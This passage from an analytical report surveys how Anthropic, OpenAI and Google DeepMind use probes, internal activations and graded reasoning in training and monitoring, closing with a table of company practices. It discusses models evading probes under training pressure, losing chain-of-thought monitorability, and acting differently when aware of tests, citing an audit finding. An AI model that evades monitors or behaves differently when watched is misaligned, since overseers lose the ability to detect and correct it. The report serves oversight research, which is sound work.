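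The OpenAI agreement weakens that reassurance but doesn't refute it, because monitoring and debugging are different from training on a probe. OpenAI reportedly considered paying 200 times Nanda's upper estimate of $25 million for rediscovering Goodfire's methods. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI would also have been buying a staff, a platform and a research programme. Still, companies may value work on internals far more than Nanda supposed.

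Goodfire's refusal doesn't establish its motive either. The company may have wanted to stay independent, or it may have expected to earn more by selling to several laboratories.

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that neural networks are more orderly than researchers believed. In one of his examples, a neuron in an old image classifier seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cars and cats, but was responding to a V shape found in both.

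Other researchers are unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as estimating that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings are understood. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the argument little more than a hunch. If Hilton is roughly right, a company that trained on internals today would be using measures of only a very small part of the model, and the unwanted behaviour could easily continue undetected in the rest.

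### Google DeepMind

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and in October 2026 it cited the accident during development of Gemini 4 Argon as an example of why. This position covers only text, so we can't infer from it whether Google would reward a model for a low probe score.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made much the same change of direction a year before Anthropic announced its new priorities. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want researchers to test their progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests whose results would change a researcher's mind about whether the work is helping.

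The team learned this partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It had also predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but its tests showed that this was mostly false. By the same standard, a developer who claims that a probe is safe to train on should first show that it keeps working under training pressure.

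One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important scientific contributions usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who plan around near-term impact may miss them. The objection matters for training on internals, which some researchers would accept only with a deep measure, one that a model can't evade without damaging its own reasoning. Finding such a measure probably requires the fundamental research that both teams now prioritize less.

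The team also thinks it can help protect written reasoning. It considers chain-of-thought monitorability fragile, because a change to the training set-up could accidentally put pressure on the reasoning. It suggests that interpretability researchers build better ways to measure any damage.

Nanda's essay is the clearest statement from anyone at Google DeepMind on using internal measures in training, though it gives his own view and not company policy. He defended the research and doubted that frontier companies would use the results soon.

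### How hard would it be to build?

Nanda would be very surprised to see internals used in frontier training in the near future, because of the engineering involved. Frontier companies run highly optimised training systems, and he thinks changing them to use internals would be a "massive pain". He expects a company to do it only for major gains and with serious political will behind it.

A commenter asked why training on internals should be so difficult, since in reinforcement learning a developer could run the model over a finished response, apply a probe to the activations, and use the score as part of the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying, though running the model a second time might require configuring it differently. He still expected resistance, because training is delicate and mistakes are very expensive.

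The commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most, with little risk of breaking anything, because a probe uses very little memory or computation. Another participant added that developers already use many kinds of tasks and feedback in post-training, and are generally short of feedback.

A rough count supports the commenters on computation. For a model with 8 billion weights and activations 4,096 numbers long, a linear probe takes about 4,000 multiplications per token while the model takes about 8 billion, so the probe adds about one part in two million. Processing each response again takes more computation. By the usual rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per weight to read or write a token and about six to train on it. Writing a token and training on it therefore takes about eight operations per weight, and a second reading would raise that to ten, an increase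 of a quarter. A company that already rereads responses for a KL penalty or for the training step itself might avoid most of this extra computation.

Nanda's argument is stronger for a loss penalty, which requires passing gradients through the probe and changing the most heavily optimised part of the system. He also expects regular retraining of the probe to be very annoying, because it adds an unusual operation in the middle of a run. The commenter disagreed about retraining too. So the engineering work may well delay the methods that put the most direct pressure on activations, but it does little to prevent the use of a plain reward penalty.

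Monitoring further reduces the work of adding a reward penalty. A company that reads activations during training, as Lindsey proposes and as Goodfire may do at OpenAI, has already built most of what the penalty needs. It might only need to send a logged number to the code that computes the reward.

For now, companies' weak incentive to train on internal measures may do more than any technical obstacle to preserve those measures for evaluation. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, a text judge reduced hallucination far more than a probe did, so a company facing a similar problem would have little reason to choose the probe. That incentive would grow if probes proved much cheaper, as Goodfire reports for its work on invented claims, or if models stopped writing down the reasoning that text judges depend on.

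### Practices and statements by company

| Company | Practice | Statement or finding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Grading written reasoning | Graders saw it by accident in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Internals in audits | Subtracting a test-awareness direction raised misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to about 8% | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Internals in audits | In 43% of audit transcripts, readouts linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made | November 2026 |
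| Anthropic | Internals in monitoring | White-box monitoring is more urgent because models may put less of their thinking into words | 3 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Grading written reasoning | Its researchers recommended leaving the reasoning unpenalised | 10 March 2025 |
| OpenAI | Grading written reasoning | Graders scored it by accident in some runs, with no clear loss of monitorability | 2026 |
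| OpenAI | Monitoring written reasoning | GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Internals in monitoring and debugging | Goodfire will analyse internals for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" | 16 November 2026 |
| Google | Grading written reasoning | Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Interpretability research | The team works directly on safety problems and tests its progress on proxy tasks | 1 December 2025 |
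| Google DeepMind | Internals in training | Nanda, giving his own view, would be very surprised to see this in frontier training soon | February 2026 |
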